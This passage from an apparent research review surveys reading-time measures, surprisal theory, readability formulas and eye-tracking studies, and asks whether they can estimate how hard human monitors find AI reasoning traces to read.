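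Boyce and Levy estimated that each extra character in a word adds about 16 milliseconds in Maze and 2 in self-paced reading. "Reference" has four more letters than "value", so if the words were otherwise alike, a Maze reader should take about 65 milliseconds longer to choose "reference". If the measured difference is 100 milliseconds, the remaining 35 need another explanation.

To find out whether x matters, it is not enough to add it and see whether the regression fits better. Even a column of random numbers will usually improve the fit slightly on the data used to estimate the regression. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, therefore fitted their models to one part of the data and tested them on the rest. The comparison is

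$$\Delta = \log p(\text{unseen times} \mid \text{model with } x) - \log p(\text{unseen times} \mid \text{model without } x)$$

A reliably positive Δ means that x helps predict reading time beyond what length, frequency and the other controls predict. Shain and colleagues ran such tests on six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points, covering all three recording methods.

A predictor can pass this test and still explain little of the variation in reading times. Boyce and Levy's best regression explained 25% of the variation in Maze times and only about 1% in self-paced reading times, even after they averaged each word's times across readers. A measure could therefore reliably track reading time over thousands of words but be of little use for predicting whether one sentence will slow one monitor.

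### Why long and short times are ambiguous

In the loan example, the reader went back from "value" to "reference". The phrase may have been confusing, or the reader may have understood it at once and wondered why a program would return the same value for every loan. The fixations could be identical whether the reader was struggling or monitoring well. A reader may also linger on a passage because it is interesting.

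Short times are also hard to interpret. Half of the readers in OneStop saw a question before each paragraph, and the other half saw it only afterwards. Those who saw the question first spent 23.1 minutes on the articles, compared with 28.9 for the others, and were still faster when the 3.5 minutes they spent reading the questions in advance are included. They also gave more correct answers, 86.9% against 81.2%, according to Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*.

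The texts were the same for both groups, so the difference came from the readers' goals. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) reports that a model identified a reader's goal with 90% accuracy from eye movements over a paragraph, and with 78% accuracy from roughly the first 1.5 seconds. A monitor looking for one specific kind of cheating will probably read differently from one asked whether anything is wrong, so their reading times are not comparable as measures of how hard the trace is to read.

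People may also speed up when they are overloaded. In *Predictability effects during reading comprehension are not modulated by a visuospatial working memory load* (2026), readers who had to hold other information in memory skipped more words and had shorter gaze durations. In the self-paced version, they read very fast, possibly as a deliberate way to cope with doing two tasks at once.

Average reading times also don't show whether someone is paying attention. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 16 datasets and found no significant difference in first fixation duration, gaze duration or total reading time between attentive and mind-wandering readers. Mind-wandering readers did, however, skip more words and fixate on each word fewer times. Each measure had data from at most eight datasets, so there could still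 be a modest difference in the times.

Researchers therefore need to ask readers what they understood. In Boyce and Levy's Maze experiment, 79% of the accurate participants answered at least five of six comprehension questions correctly, compared with 22% of those who had mostly been guessing. Questions are even more important under a time limit, because readers cannot take more time over a hard text and some of the difficulty may show only in what they fail to understand. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) gave people 30, 60 or 90 seconds for a text and tested them with multiple-choice questions and free recall.

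According to Berzak and colleagues, most public eye-tracking datasets omit comprehension questions or use simple ones to check attention. The exception they name for English, SB-SAT, has 20 questions, while OneStop has 486. The largest multilingual collection, MECO, covers 1,189 people reading in their native languages. Jakobi and colleagues maintain an online survey of eye-tracking datasets that describes each by more than 55 features, and they have built software for downloading the public ones.

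OneStop's questions can also be used to tell apart kinds of misunderstanding. Among people who had not seen the question in advance, 10.3% of answers reflected a misreading of the relevant passage, 5.8% drew on another part of the paragraph, and 2.7% had no support in the text. The monitor who was misled by "reference value" made the first kind of mistake.

Eye movements cannot yet replace comprehension questions. Shubi and colleagues trained models to predict whether a reader would answer a particular question correctly. Adding eye movements to the text improved predictions only slightly, if at all, over using the text alone. They could not tell whether this was because of their models, the amount of data, or the eye movements themselves, which may contain too little information about what a person has understood.

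Even a correct answer to a comprehension question does not show that a monitor will judge the trace correctly.

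## How well does surprisal predict reading difficulty?

For long reasoning traces, a measure that a computer could calculate from the text alone would be far more practical than timing readers, and surprisal is the leading candidate. The surprisal of a word w, given the words before it, is

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

in bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, because 1024 is 2 to the power of 10. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. A word that was certain to come next would have a surprisal of zero.

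Researchers can't observe these probabilities directly, so they have to estimate them. One way is the cloze task, in which people see the beginning of a sentence and write what they think comes next. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, give the example "The children went outside to". More than 90% of people continue with "play", so the word has a surprisal of less than 0.16 bits. After "My brother came inside to", almost nobody writes "play", although it makes sense there. The task can't measure probabilities below about 5 to 10% well, because an answer that one person in a thousand would give is unlikely to turn up.

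Most researchers now take the probabilities from a language model, which serves as the reference model. It gives every possible next word a probability, however small. If the model splits a word into several tokens, researchers add the tokens' surprisals, because the probability of the whole word is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

### Why an unexpected word should take effort

*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) traces surprisal theory to two papers. Hale (2001) proposed that people read a word more slowly the less probable it is, and took the probabilities from a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure word by word. Levy (2008) added that the effort goes into revising, at each new word, how likely each possible interpretation of the sentence seems.

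The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much belief has to move. If c is the context, w the new word and T an interpretation, it is

$$D = \sum_T p(T \mid c, w)\,\log_2 \frac{p(T \mid c, w)}{p(T \mid c)}$$

If each interpretation covers the complete sentence, including the words still to come, the new word either fits an interpretation or rules it out. The reader then drops the interpretations it rules out and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/p(w | c) so that they add up to 1 again. Every fraction in the formula therefore equals 1/p(w | c), and D equals −log₂ p(w | c), which is the word's surprisal.

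For example, suppose a sentence could continue in eight equally likely ways. If the next word fits four of them, its probability is 1/2, the reader's belief in each of the four doubles, and the update is 1 bit. If it fits only one, its probability is 1/8, the reader's belief in that one rises eightfold, and the update is 3 bits.

Another view is that prediction merely gives readers a head start. Smith and Levy describe a simple version in which the reader guesses each word in advance. If the guess is right, which happens with probability p, reading takes some basic time. If it is wrong, the reader needs a fixed extra time to recover. The average is

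$$t = t_{\text{basic}} + (1-p)\,t_{\text{recovery}}$$

so reading time depends on the probability itself instead of its logarithm.

The two views differ most for very unlikely words. If a word's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the guessing account predicts that average reading time rises by half the time needed to recover from a wrong guess, but a further drop from 0.001 to 0.0001 makes almost no difference. In surprisal theory, the first drop adds only 1.2 bits of surprisal and the second adds 3.3. *Prediction in reading*, a review of this research, explains that on the logarithmic view equal ratios should have equal effects, so 0.05 compared with 0.1 should have the same effect as 0.5 compared with 1. This matters for difficult text, which contains many words that nobody would have guessed. If the guessing account were right, an unusual word and a bizarre one would take almost the same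 time to read.

Smith and Levy also give a reason for a logarithmic relationship that does not involve interpretations of sentences. They suppose that people process a word in small pieces, as when a listener who has heard "can-" has already started processing "candy", and that less predictable pieces take longer. The word's probability is the product of the pieces' probabilities, and its processing time is the sum of their times. Because a logarithm turns products into sums, the total time will depend on the logarithm of the word's probability if the pieces are small enough, under almost any rule relating a single piece's time to its probability. Smith and Levy acknowledge less evidence for this kind of processing in reading than in listening.

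### Milliseconds per bit

Smith and Levy tested the competing accounts on two large datasets, one of eye movements and one of self-paced reading, by fitting a curve without assuming its shape in advance. Reading time rose linearly with surprisal, from words that were almost certain to words with a probability of one in a million, or about 20 bits. The slope for English was 3.75 milliseconds per bit.

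In *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) examined whether surprisal also predicts reading times in languages other than English. They tested whether surprisal from a multilingual model improved the prediction of unseen gaze durations. The eye movements came from the MECO collection, in which between 29 and 54 native speakers of each language read 12 short encyclopedia-style articles. Translators kept the content the same across languages, which included Finnish, Hebrew, Korean and Turkish as well as English and several related languages.

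Surprisal improved predictions of reading time in all 11 languages. Each extra bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds to the reading time for the word itself, and up to 2 milliseconds for the next word. The effect was smallest in Hebrew. Models that allowed a curved relationship between surprisal and reading time predicted no better than linear models.

They also tested contextual entropy, the surprisal a reader should expect before seeing the word. It is high after "My favourite city is" and low after "The capital of France is". Adding it to surprisal improved predictions of gaze duration in eight languages, though significantly in only three. Replacing surprisal with contextual entropy usually made the predictions worse. Readers may slow down a little in anticipation of an unpredictable word, but the word that appears affects reading time more.

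The slope is small in practice. At 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, a 10-bit word takes 18 to 36 milliseconds longer to read than a 1-bit word of the same length and frequency. If one text averages 2 bits more per word than another, its words are typically a quarter as probable. Over 5,000 words, this difference adds 20 to 40 seconds to a reading time of about 20 minutes, or up to a minute including the delay on the following words. If the harder text takes more than a few minutes longer to read, surprisal at the usual slope cannot explain why.

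The relationship between surprisal and reading time is better established than its shape. Shain and colleagues compared several possible curves on their six English datasets. A straight line in surprisal predicted unseen reading times better than a straight line in probability, and better than curves that rose faster or slower than surprisal. However, the differences were often slight. A somewhat steeper rise fitted better in one self-paced reading dataset, and also when the probabilities came from the two largest models.

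If reading difficulty rises linearly with surprisal, only the total number of bits matters, so one word with 20 extra bits adds as much difficulty as ten words with 2 extra bits each. If the relationship curves upwards, one very surprising word is harder to read than the same surprisal spread over a sentence. Shain and colleagues could not rule out a slight curve.

The strongest evidence for the guessing account came from Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), who measured self-paced reading of sentences they had written for the study and estimated predictability with the cloze task. Shain and colleagues reanalysed their data using probabilities from GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019, and the results favoured a logarithmic relationship. FORRT's *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists an attempt by Buggy and colleagues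 (2026) to repeat the experiment with eye tracking, which also produced a logarithmic result.

Chinese seemed to be an exception, because two earlier studies had found no reliable effect of surprisal. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) suspected that those studies had used too little data and unsuitable language models. They trained five models on Chinese text and tested them on more than 570,000 reading times from people who read a detective novel, news reports or encyclopedia-style passages. Surprisal improved the fit to reading times for every model, text and measure. The effect could still be weak, with correlations in the news reports of at most 0.04 for first fixation duration and 0.23 for total reading time.

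### Better language models can be worse models of readers

Language models that predict text better also give better estimates of what readers find unexpected, but only up to a point. Shain and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters and is much better at predicting text.

*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) reviews research on how model size affects surprisal's fit to reading times. Oh and Schuler (2023) reported that the fit improves as models grow and then declines. Later work found the same pattern in four model families and four reading datasets. The pattern persisted when researchers removed the test passages from the training data. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that large models' surprisal was too low because they had already seen the passages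 in training.

Zhu and colleagues summarise other explanations. Large models may be too good at predicting rare words because they have learned associations that few readers know. For example, a model trained on thousands of chemistry papers may predict the name of a compound with near certainty where an ordinary reader would not have thought of it. Large models also predict reading times that are too short for names and too long for grammatical words such as "of". Another proposal is that readers respond mainly to simple statistics about which words tend to follow one another, while large models learn more complicated patterns.

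The Chinese results complicate the findings above. The table shows how much surprisal improved the fit to total reading time, measured in log-likelihood and averaged over the later part of training. Two predictors unrelated to reading time would add only about 1 unit by chance. The figures depend on the amount of data, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Text | Model with 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
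|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The largest model predicted reading times best for the novel and by far the worst for the encyclopedia-style passages, although all the models had the same design and training data. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the decline in fit came from surprisal tracking simple word statistics less closely, by correlating each model's surprisal with that of a trigram model, which predicts a word from the two before it. As training went on, this correlation fell by 0.19 from its peak for both the novel and the news reports. Yet the largest model lost only 3% of its peak fit to total reading times for the novel, compared with 24% for the news reports, so simple word statistics can't be the whole explanation. Genre might explain some of the difference, but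 the novel was the only story among the three texts and differed from the others in many other ways.

Researchers may also have been taking surprisal from the wrong layer of the model. A language model normally predicts the next word after its last layer. A technique called the logit lens applies the final prediction step to an earlier layer, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) found that surprisal from the inner layers of large models could match reading times well even where surprisal from the last layer did not. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026) reports that the same study also found early layers better for quick responses such as gaze duration, and later layers better for slower ones such as times in the Maze task.

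Computing surprisal at every layer of an 80-layer model gives 80 versions of the measure, and one of them may fit a particular dataset by luck. Hayakawa and Saggion guarded against this by choosing the best layer on 11 texts and testing it on a twelfth. The chosen layer generally did better than the final layer, but only slightly.

### Different readers and divided attention

A reference model gives a word the same surprisal value for every reader. Hayakawa and Saggion tested whether the same values suit readers with different knowledge of English. They used eye movements from 1,001 people reading English as a second language, and compared the 276 who did best on a vocabulary test with the 228 who did worst. For each of 12 language models, they calculated which layers best predicted each group's reading times.

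For gaze duration, the useful layers were deeper for the weaker group in 10 of the 12 models. Later layers tend to draw on more of the context, so this fits the idea that readers with a small vocabulary use context to work out words that others recognise at once. But the average shift was only 2.4% of a model's depth, and nearly two thirds of it came from two of the three Gemma models. For total reading time, the shift appeared in only 4 models. The study shows that proficiency can change which surprisal values fit best, but it gives no simple way to adjust them for a less proficient reader. It also concerns general vocabulary, and a monitor who speaks perfect English but knows no chemistry may differ from a chemist in other ways.

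Attention may change the effect of surprisal too. *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan* tested 175 people, with another 96 in a replication. They read short articles one word at a time while keeping track of the words' colours, and this second task reduced the effect of predictability on reading time. The memory task in the 2026 visuospatial study described earlier left the effect unchanged, so the kind of distraction may matter. Someone who checks calculations while reading also has a second task, and the usual slope may not apply to them.

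### Sentences that lead readers astray

Surprisal fails most dramatically on garden-path sentences, whose beginnings lead readers into a wrong interpretation. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give this example:

> The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef.

When a sentence begins "The girl fed the lamb was", most readers first assume that the girl is feeding a lamb. At "was" they have to reinterpret the sentence, because somebody has fed lamb to the girl. The wording "The girl who was fed the lamb" prevents this misreading, so the difference in reading time between the two versions measures how much the misreading slows readers down.

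Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this delay in self-paced reading with 2,000 participants. In sentences like the one above, readers took more than 300 milliseconds longer over "was" and the two words after it. Surprisal from GPT-2 correctly predicted a slowdown, since it was about 4 bits higher for those words in the misleading version. But in the ordinary sentences that the same people read, each bit of surprisal added only about 2 milliseconds, so the predicted delay is about 8 milliseconds, almost 40 times too small.

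The comparison follows van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), who estimated the slope on ordinary sentences and then applied it to garden-path sentences. This is a fair test of the strong form of surprisal theory, which attributes all difficulty to the improbability of words and so implies that each bit of surprisal should add the same difficulty in every sentence.

A language model may be able to keep many interpretations of a sentence open at once, while a person keeps only a few. If so, a person who has already discarded the right interpretation would find "was" far more surprising than the model's predictions imply, and the theory could still be right. To test this, Timkey and colleagues trained 20 models that build explicit grammatical analyses as they predict words, and varied the number of analyses a model could keep from 1 to 1,000.

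Keeping fewer analyses generally increased the predicted delay, although when the models kept only one, their analyses were so poor that even the clear sentences became surprising. The predicted delays were far too small at every setting. In the most extreme test, the researchers left the models with only the wrong interpretation by removing every analysis in which the girl receives the lamb, but the surprisal of "was" still did not rise nearly enough. The models that kept many analyses also predicted reading times for ordinary sentences better, whereas if the explanation were right, the models that kept few should have done so.

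Timkey and colleagues suggest that readers may need a separate process to repair a failed interpretation. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study from the same group, in which surprisal could account for the delay when readers did not go back to earlier words but greatly underpredicted how often they did go back. A sudden peak in surprisal might therefore help locate where an interpretation fails but give little idea of how much work the repair will take.

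This weakness could matter for compressed reasoning traces because compressed text often leaves out the small grammatical words that make these sentences clear. Adding "who was" clarifies the sentence about the girl and the lamb, and "that" does the same in "The girl found that the lamb remained calm". If leaving out such words misleads readers, surprisal would understate how hard compressed traces are to read. However, the experiments used single sentences in full English, not terse notes.

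### Words that depend on distant words

Standard surprisal also leaves out difficulty that comes from memory. In "The fee that the bank that the lender owns charges is wrong", the reader has to connect "is" to "fee" across eight other words. In Gibson's dependency locality theory, such connections become harder to make as the distance between the two words grows. Surprisal alone doesn't explain why distance itself would add difficulty.

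*Dependency Resolution Difficulty Increases with Distance in Persian Separable Complex Predicates* tested distance and predictability together. Persian has verbs made of two parts that other words can separate, somewhat as English can separate the parts of "look up" in "look the number up". The experiments varied the distance between the parts and how predictable the second part was. Readers were slower at the second part when it was farther from the first, whether or not they could easily predict it. Predictability had only a weak effect, and its 95% interval included zero.

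Lossy-context surprisal, which Futrell and colleagues proposed in 2020, brings memory and prediction together. It calculates the probability of a word from an imperfect memory m of the context instead of the context itself:

$$s_{\text{lossy}}(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid m(w_{<t}))$$

In the sentence about the fee, a language model tracks all three nouns and predicts three verbs. A reader who has lost track of one noun expects only two verbs, so the third is a surprise. According to Cotterell, Hahn and colleagues (2022) developed a version of surprisal that keeps the parts of the context most useful for prediction within a fixed memory budget. Three experiments confirmed its predictions for sentences of this type, which differed sharply from those of standard surprisal.

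In principle, the same reasoning applies to longer texts. If a trace defines r as a ratio on the first page and next uses it on the tenth, a model with the whole trace in its context can predict r easily, but a person may have forgotten what it means. The experiments on memory covered single sentences, so they don't show how large this effect would be over several pages.

### Does a good fit explain anything?

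Two critiques from 2026 question what we can conclude from the correlation between surprisal and reading times. Cotterell argues that surprisal theory is a tautology unless researchers specify the language model in advance. For any pattern of difficulty, someone could construct a language model whose surprisal matches it.

The construction is simple. Let d be the difficulty of each possible next word w in context c. With 2 as the base, so that the result is in bits, define

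$$q(w \mid c) = \frac{2^{-d(w \mid c)}}{\sum_{w'} 2^{-d(w' \mid c)}}$$

Suppose only three words can follow "The program returns the", and their difficulties are 1 for "value", 2 for "result" and 3 for "marinade". The formula gives them probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and so surprisals of about 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits. Each surprisal is the word's difficulty minus about 0.19, so surprisal predicts difficulty perfectly. It would do so even if people found "marinade" the easiest of the three. Cotterell proves that the method yields a proper language model as long as the difficulty of ending a sentence has an upper limit.

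Defenders of surprisal theory can answer that nobody proposes to use just any model. Cotterell agrees, and argues that for two decades researchers avoided the problem by assuming that the right model was the one that best predicts ordinary text. This assumption made the theory testable, because models that predicted text better also had to fit reading times better. Evidence that larger models can fit reading times worse has undermined it. Researchers have since tended to pick whichever model fits reading times best, which makes the theory much harder to refute.

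Yoshida and colleagues (2026) trained language models directly on reading times for garden-path sentences until the models' surprisal reproduced the delays. Cotterell compares repairing surprisal theory in this way to searching for Vulcan, a planet that astronomers proposed to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit and never found. The comparison has limits, because researchers cannot yet make surprisal fit everything. The retrained models still failed to reproduce some known effects of memory.

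Another defence is that readers predict as well as they can with limited memory and attention, which would explain why a perfect predictor fits them badly. Cotterell accepts this as long as the limits come from independent evidence about memory. If researchers may adjust the limits after seeing the reading times, they gain a new way to explain any result. Lossy-context surprisal partly meets this condition because its account of forgetting comes from general principles, though its word probabilities still come from GPT-2.

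The tautology does not undermine the measured slopes. GPT-2 was not trained on reading times, so its surprisal could have failed to predict them, and on garden-path sentences it largely does fail. But researchers often prefer GPT-2 because it has fitted earlier reading data well, so its success on similar data is not wholly independent evidence. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing the model before collecting reading times and testing it on new readers and texts.

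Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object for a different reason, which is that models with similar surprisal values can arrive at them in very different ways. They compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, three language models of similar size, on about 52,000 sentence endings that people had supplied in a cloze task. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92. Pythia matched people best, but with a correlation of only 0.45, and the models matched people less closely on unlikely endings.

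The logit lens showed large differences between the models' internal predictions. In Pythia's early layers, the top predictions were mostly strings of punctuation, and real words appeared only later. GPT-2's predictions were mostly words in nearly every layer. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that researchers who treat such models as interchangeable are testing several different theories under one name, and that a good fit does not explain how people read.

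They also point to an error in Natural Stories, a popular dataset that over 120 papers cite. In May 2025, its maintainers announced that its self-paced reading times had been misaligned with the text by one word. Surprisal had successfully predicted these times for years, so Buxó-Lugo and colleagues ask what researchers had learned about effort on a particular word if they had been looking at the wrong one. Spillover may partly explain why the predictions still worked, since a word's surprisal also affects the time spent on neighbouring words. Natural Stories is one of the six datasets that Shain and colleagues used, and the one that favoured a steeper curve, but their results from the other five do not depend on it.

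Futrell and colleagues had argued that surprisal theory has an advantage because it doesn't specify how readers process text. In Levy's derivation, the difficulty of updating an interpretation depends only on the probability of the word, whatever kind of interpretation it is. The theory therefore describes the problem readers solve, but not how they solve it. Cotterell adds that the objection from Buxó-Lugo and colleagues would count against any measurement of a theory of this kind, and that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues never define what makes a model a "black box".

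For someone who only wants to estimate reading difficulty, whether a model's probabilities predict readers' behaviour matters more than how the model produces them. But how it produces them becomes important when the model is applied to a different kind of text. Two models may give similar probabilities for newspaper articles and different ones for a page of terse algebra, and their accuracy on the articles would not show which is closer to a human reader on the algebra.

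## Do measures built on ordinary prose work on reasoning traces?

Most of the evidence on reading times and surprisal comes from human-written newspaper articles, stories and encyclopedia-style passages. Nobody seems to have timed people reading reasoning traces, so the case for using these measures on traces depends on how well they work on similar material, such as model-written prose, computer code and mathematical proofs.

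### Scoring a whole passage

Surprisal applies to single words, but a developer may want one score for a whole trace. Readability formulas have provided such scores for ordinary text since the first half of the twentieth century. Rudolf Flesch published the best-known one in 1948:

$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.8 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

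Higher scores mean easier text. The later Flesch–Kincaid formula uses the same two ratios to estimate the US school grade for which a text is suitable:

$$\text{Grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Neither formula takes account of word order, so shuffling the words within every sentence leaves the score unchanged.

Ehara (2026), in *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal*, converted school grades into surprisal. If sentence length stays the same, a text rises by one grade when its average word length increases by 1/11.8, or about 0.085, syllables. Longer words tend to be rarer, and in English each additional syllable goes with about 3.1 more bits of surprisal. One grade therefore corresponds to about 0.085 × 3.1 = 0.26 bits per word. By Ehara's estimate, children's vocabulary grows at nearly the same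 rate, 0.23 bits a year.

This is surprisal based only on how common a word is in the language. "Marinade" gets the same value in a recipe as in an algebra problem, so the formulas miss much of what makes garbled text strange. The interpretation also fails for sentence length, which has only about an eighth to a quarter of the weight it would have if the formulas measured surprisal. Ehara notes that any formula that adds up scores for words can be rewritten as surprisal under some invented set of probabilities, and calls that result "empty", much as Cotterell argued about surprisal theory. The conversion is informative because it is compared with real word frequencies.

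### Readability scores against eye movements

*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* tested 20 readability measures on 638 adults, of whom 278 had learned English as a second language. The participants read paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles, either in the original or in a simpler version written by experienced language teachers. About 106 people read each version of each paragraph.

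Comparing two versions of one paragraph separates the difficulty of the writing from the difficulty of the topic. For each pair, the researchers calculated how much a readability score changed and how much readers' eye movements changed, then correlated the two:

$$r = \text{corr}\left(\text{score}_{\text{original}} - \text{score}_{\text{simplified}},\; \text{reading}_{\text{original}} - \text{reading}_{\text{simplified}}\right)$$

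They did this for the total time spent on each word, the share of words readers skipped, and the number of times readers jumped back.

| Measure | How well it tracked the change in reading |
|---|---|
| Average surprisal | Best overall |
| Word length, word frequency and the entropy of the next word | As good as the best readability scores or better, in most tests |
| Dale–Chall and Coleman–Liau | Strongest of the traditional formulas |
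| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three other models asked for a school grade | Weak, and often not statistically significant |
| Lexile and TextEvaluator, two commercial systems | Especially weak |
| Measures of memory load, such as the distance between related words | Not significant in most tests |

The results were similar for native and non-native speakers, and for people who read with a particular question in mind. This is encouraging for monitoring, since many monitors will be looking for something specific.

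The prompted models' poor performance also matters for autoraters, because it shows that a capable model's judgment of a text can be an unreliable guide to how easily people read it. However, asking for a school grade is cruder than using the Google DeepMind rubric, which is designed to find passages that nobody could follow.

Surprisal ranked the texts well but badly underestimated how much the simplification helped. The simplified articles averaged 4.77 bits per word, 0.24 fewer than the originals' 5.01. At 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, plus up to 2 more on the following word, readers should have saved at most about 1.4 milliseconds per word. Native speakers saved 12 milliseconds per word and non-native speakers saved 32. Some of the saving probably came from shorter and more common words, and some from less rereading, which the per-bit estimate leaves out because it covers only the first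 pass over a word. Surprisal may therefore be more useful for ranking two versions of a trace than for predicting how much longer one will take to read.

Easier reading also doesn't guarantee better understanding. The evaluation cites several studies in which native-speaking adults found simplified texts much easier to read but understood them hardly any better.

### Prose that a model wrote

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written news articles with machine rewrites. The team asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 articles in its own words, keeping the same facts. It refused four because of sensitive content, which left 496 pairs. The team then trained a language model on existing eye-tracking data to predict how long readers would look at each word, rather than recording people's eye movements as they read these texts.

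| Average per article | Human original | Model's rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 511 | 496 |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

The difference of 3.5 milliseconds per word is small compared with the predictor's typical error of about 15 milliseconds per word on texts it had not seen. Random errors largely cancel out over 496 pairs, but a consistent bias would not. The predictor was trained only on data from people reading human prose, so its errors on machine prose might all be in the same direction.

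The rewrites had about 6.5% lower surprisal than the originals, but their predicted time per word went up because their words were longer and rarer. An estimate based on surprisal alone would have gone down. The increase tended to be largest for the articles that GPT-5.6 Terra shortened most. Compressed traces might follow the same pattern, although these rewrites kept their full grammar.

*EMTeC* (Bolliger, Haller and colleagues, 2024) measured reading times for machine prose by recording the eye movements of 107 native English speakers as they read texts by three language models. The texts included stories, poems, arguments, summaries and news articles, but no reasoning traces. Each model wrote with five methods of choosing the next word from its probabilities. Readers answered a comprehension question about each text and rated how difficult and engaging it was.

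Bolliger and colleagues also published the probabilities that the models assigned to words as they wrote. Researchers can therefore compare a text's surprisal for the model that wrote it with its surprisal for an outside model, and see which better matches how people read the text. The same comparison would be informative for reasoning traces.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, studied a task closer to a monitor's. They tracked the eyes of 24 people who read pairs of responses to a prompt, rated each response and chose the better one, with the option to skip prompts they didn't know enough about to judge. Participants read the responses they preferred differently from those they rejected. But they were judging overall quality, and the researchers had deliberately picked the two most contrasting responses to each prompt, so their job was easier than that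 of a monitor looking for one bad step in a plausible trace.

### Code and proofs

Many traces contain code or algebra, which people read differently from ordinary prose. There is some evidence that code with higher surprisal is also harder to understand. In *Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?*, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan (2020) showed programmers fragments of code that did the same thing but differed in surprisal. The programmers took longer to answer questions correctly about the versions with higher surprisal.

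General-purpose scores have done worse. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino and colleagues (2021) tested 121 measures of code, its documentation and its readers, and found that none captured how well 63 developers understood pieces of code. The two results are compatible because the first study held the meaning of the code fixed, while this one compared pieces of code that did different things. A measure may show which wording of the same content is easier to understand even if it can't be used to compare the difficulty of different problems.

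*Eye Movements in Code Reading* (Busjahn et al., 2015) found that novice programmers read code less linearly than ordinary text, and that experts read it less linearly still. This weakens the connection with surprisal, which assumes that the reader has just read the preceding words. Someone who jumps from a function's name to its last line has seen a different context from the one the reference model used.

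Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded eye movements while mathematicians and new undergraduates judged whether proofs were valid. This task is probably the nearest thing to a person checking a reasoning trace. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more than the students did, which suggests they were working out the unstated reasons why one line followed from another. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features.

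Jumping back counted as a sign of difficult text in the readability evaluation, but it seems to be part of how skilled readers check proofs. It may also have been part of skilled reading in the loan example.

### Whose predictions?

*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) states that using a language model as a stand-in for readers assumes the model's training text approximates the language people have experienced. This assumption is plausible for newspaper prose, but it fails if the reference model has learned from reasoning traces that the human readers have never seen.

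The worst model to use for computing surprisal is the one that wrote the trace. Training can shift a model's wording away from human language, and its probabilities shift too. If it has come to write "owner-gated" wherever a person would write "only owners can", it will assign "owner-gated" a high probability, and surprisal would stay low however strange the text became to people. A recent model from another developer may have a milder form of the problem if its training data included machine-written reasoning.

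Even without any drift, current models are poor stand-ins for human readers because they predict text too well. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) attributes this to two kinds of memory. One is knowledge retained from training. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 learned from as many as 15 trillion. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers do not.

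The other kind is memory of the current text, which does not fade with distance in a Transformer. Oh and Linzen cite experiments in which limiting a model's access to earlier words brought its predictions closer to human reading times. But most of the evidence is correlational, and they call for experiments that vary the amount of text between two mentions of the same thing.

Using an older or smaller model is a partial remedy. The readability evaluation calculated surprisal with 32 models, from 70 million to 13 billion parameters. Surprisal from the models that predicted text less well generally matched how people read more closely. This advantage was much smaller when the researchers compared two versions of the same paragraph, and it disappeared for backward jumps. The choice of model may therefore matter less for comparing two wordings of one trace than for comparing traces on different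 subjects.

Another advantage of GPT-2 is that its training data predates reasoning models. But it can process only 1,024 tokens at once, so long traces must be split into pieces. That might make its memory a little more like a person's, although people forget gradually and GPT-2 loses everything before the current piece.

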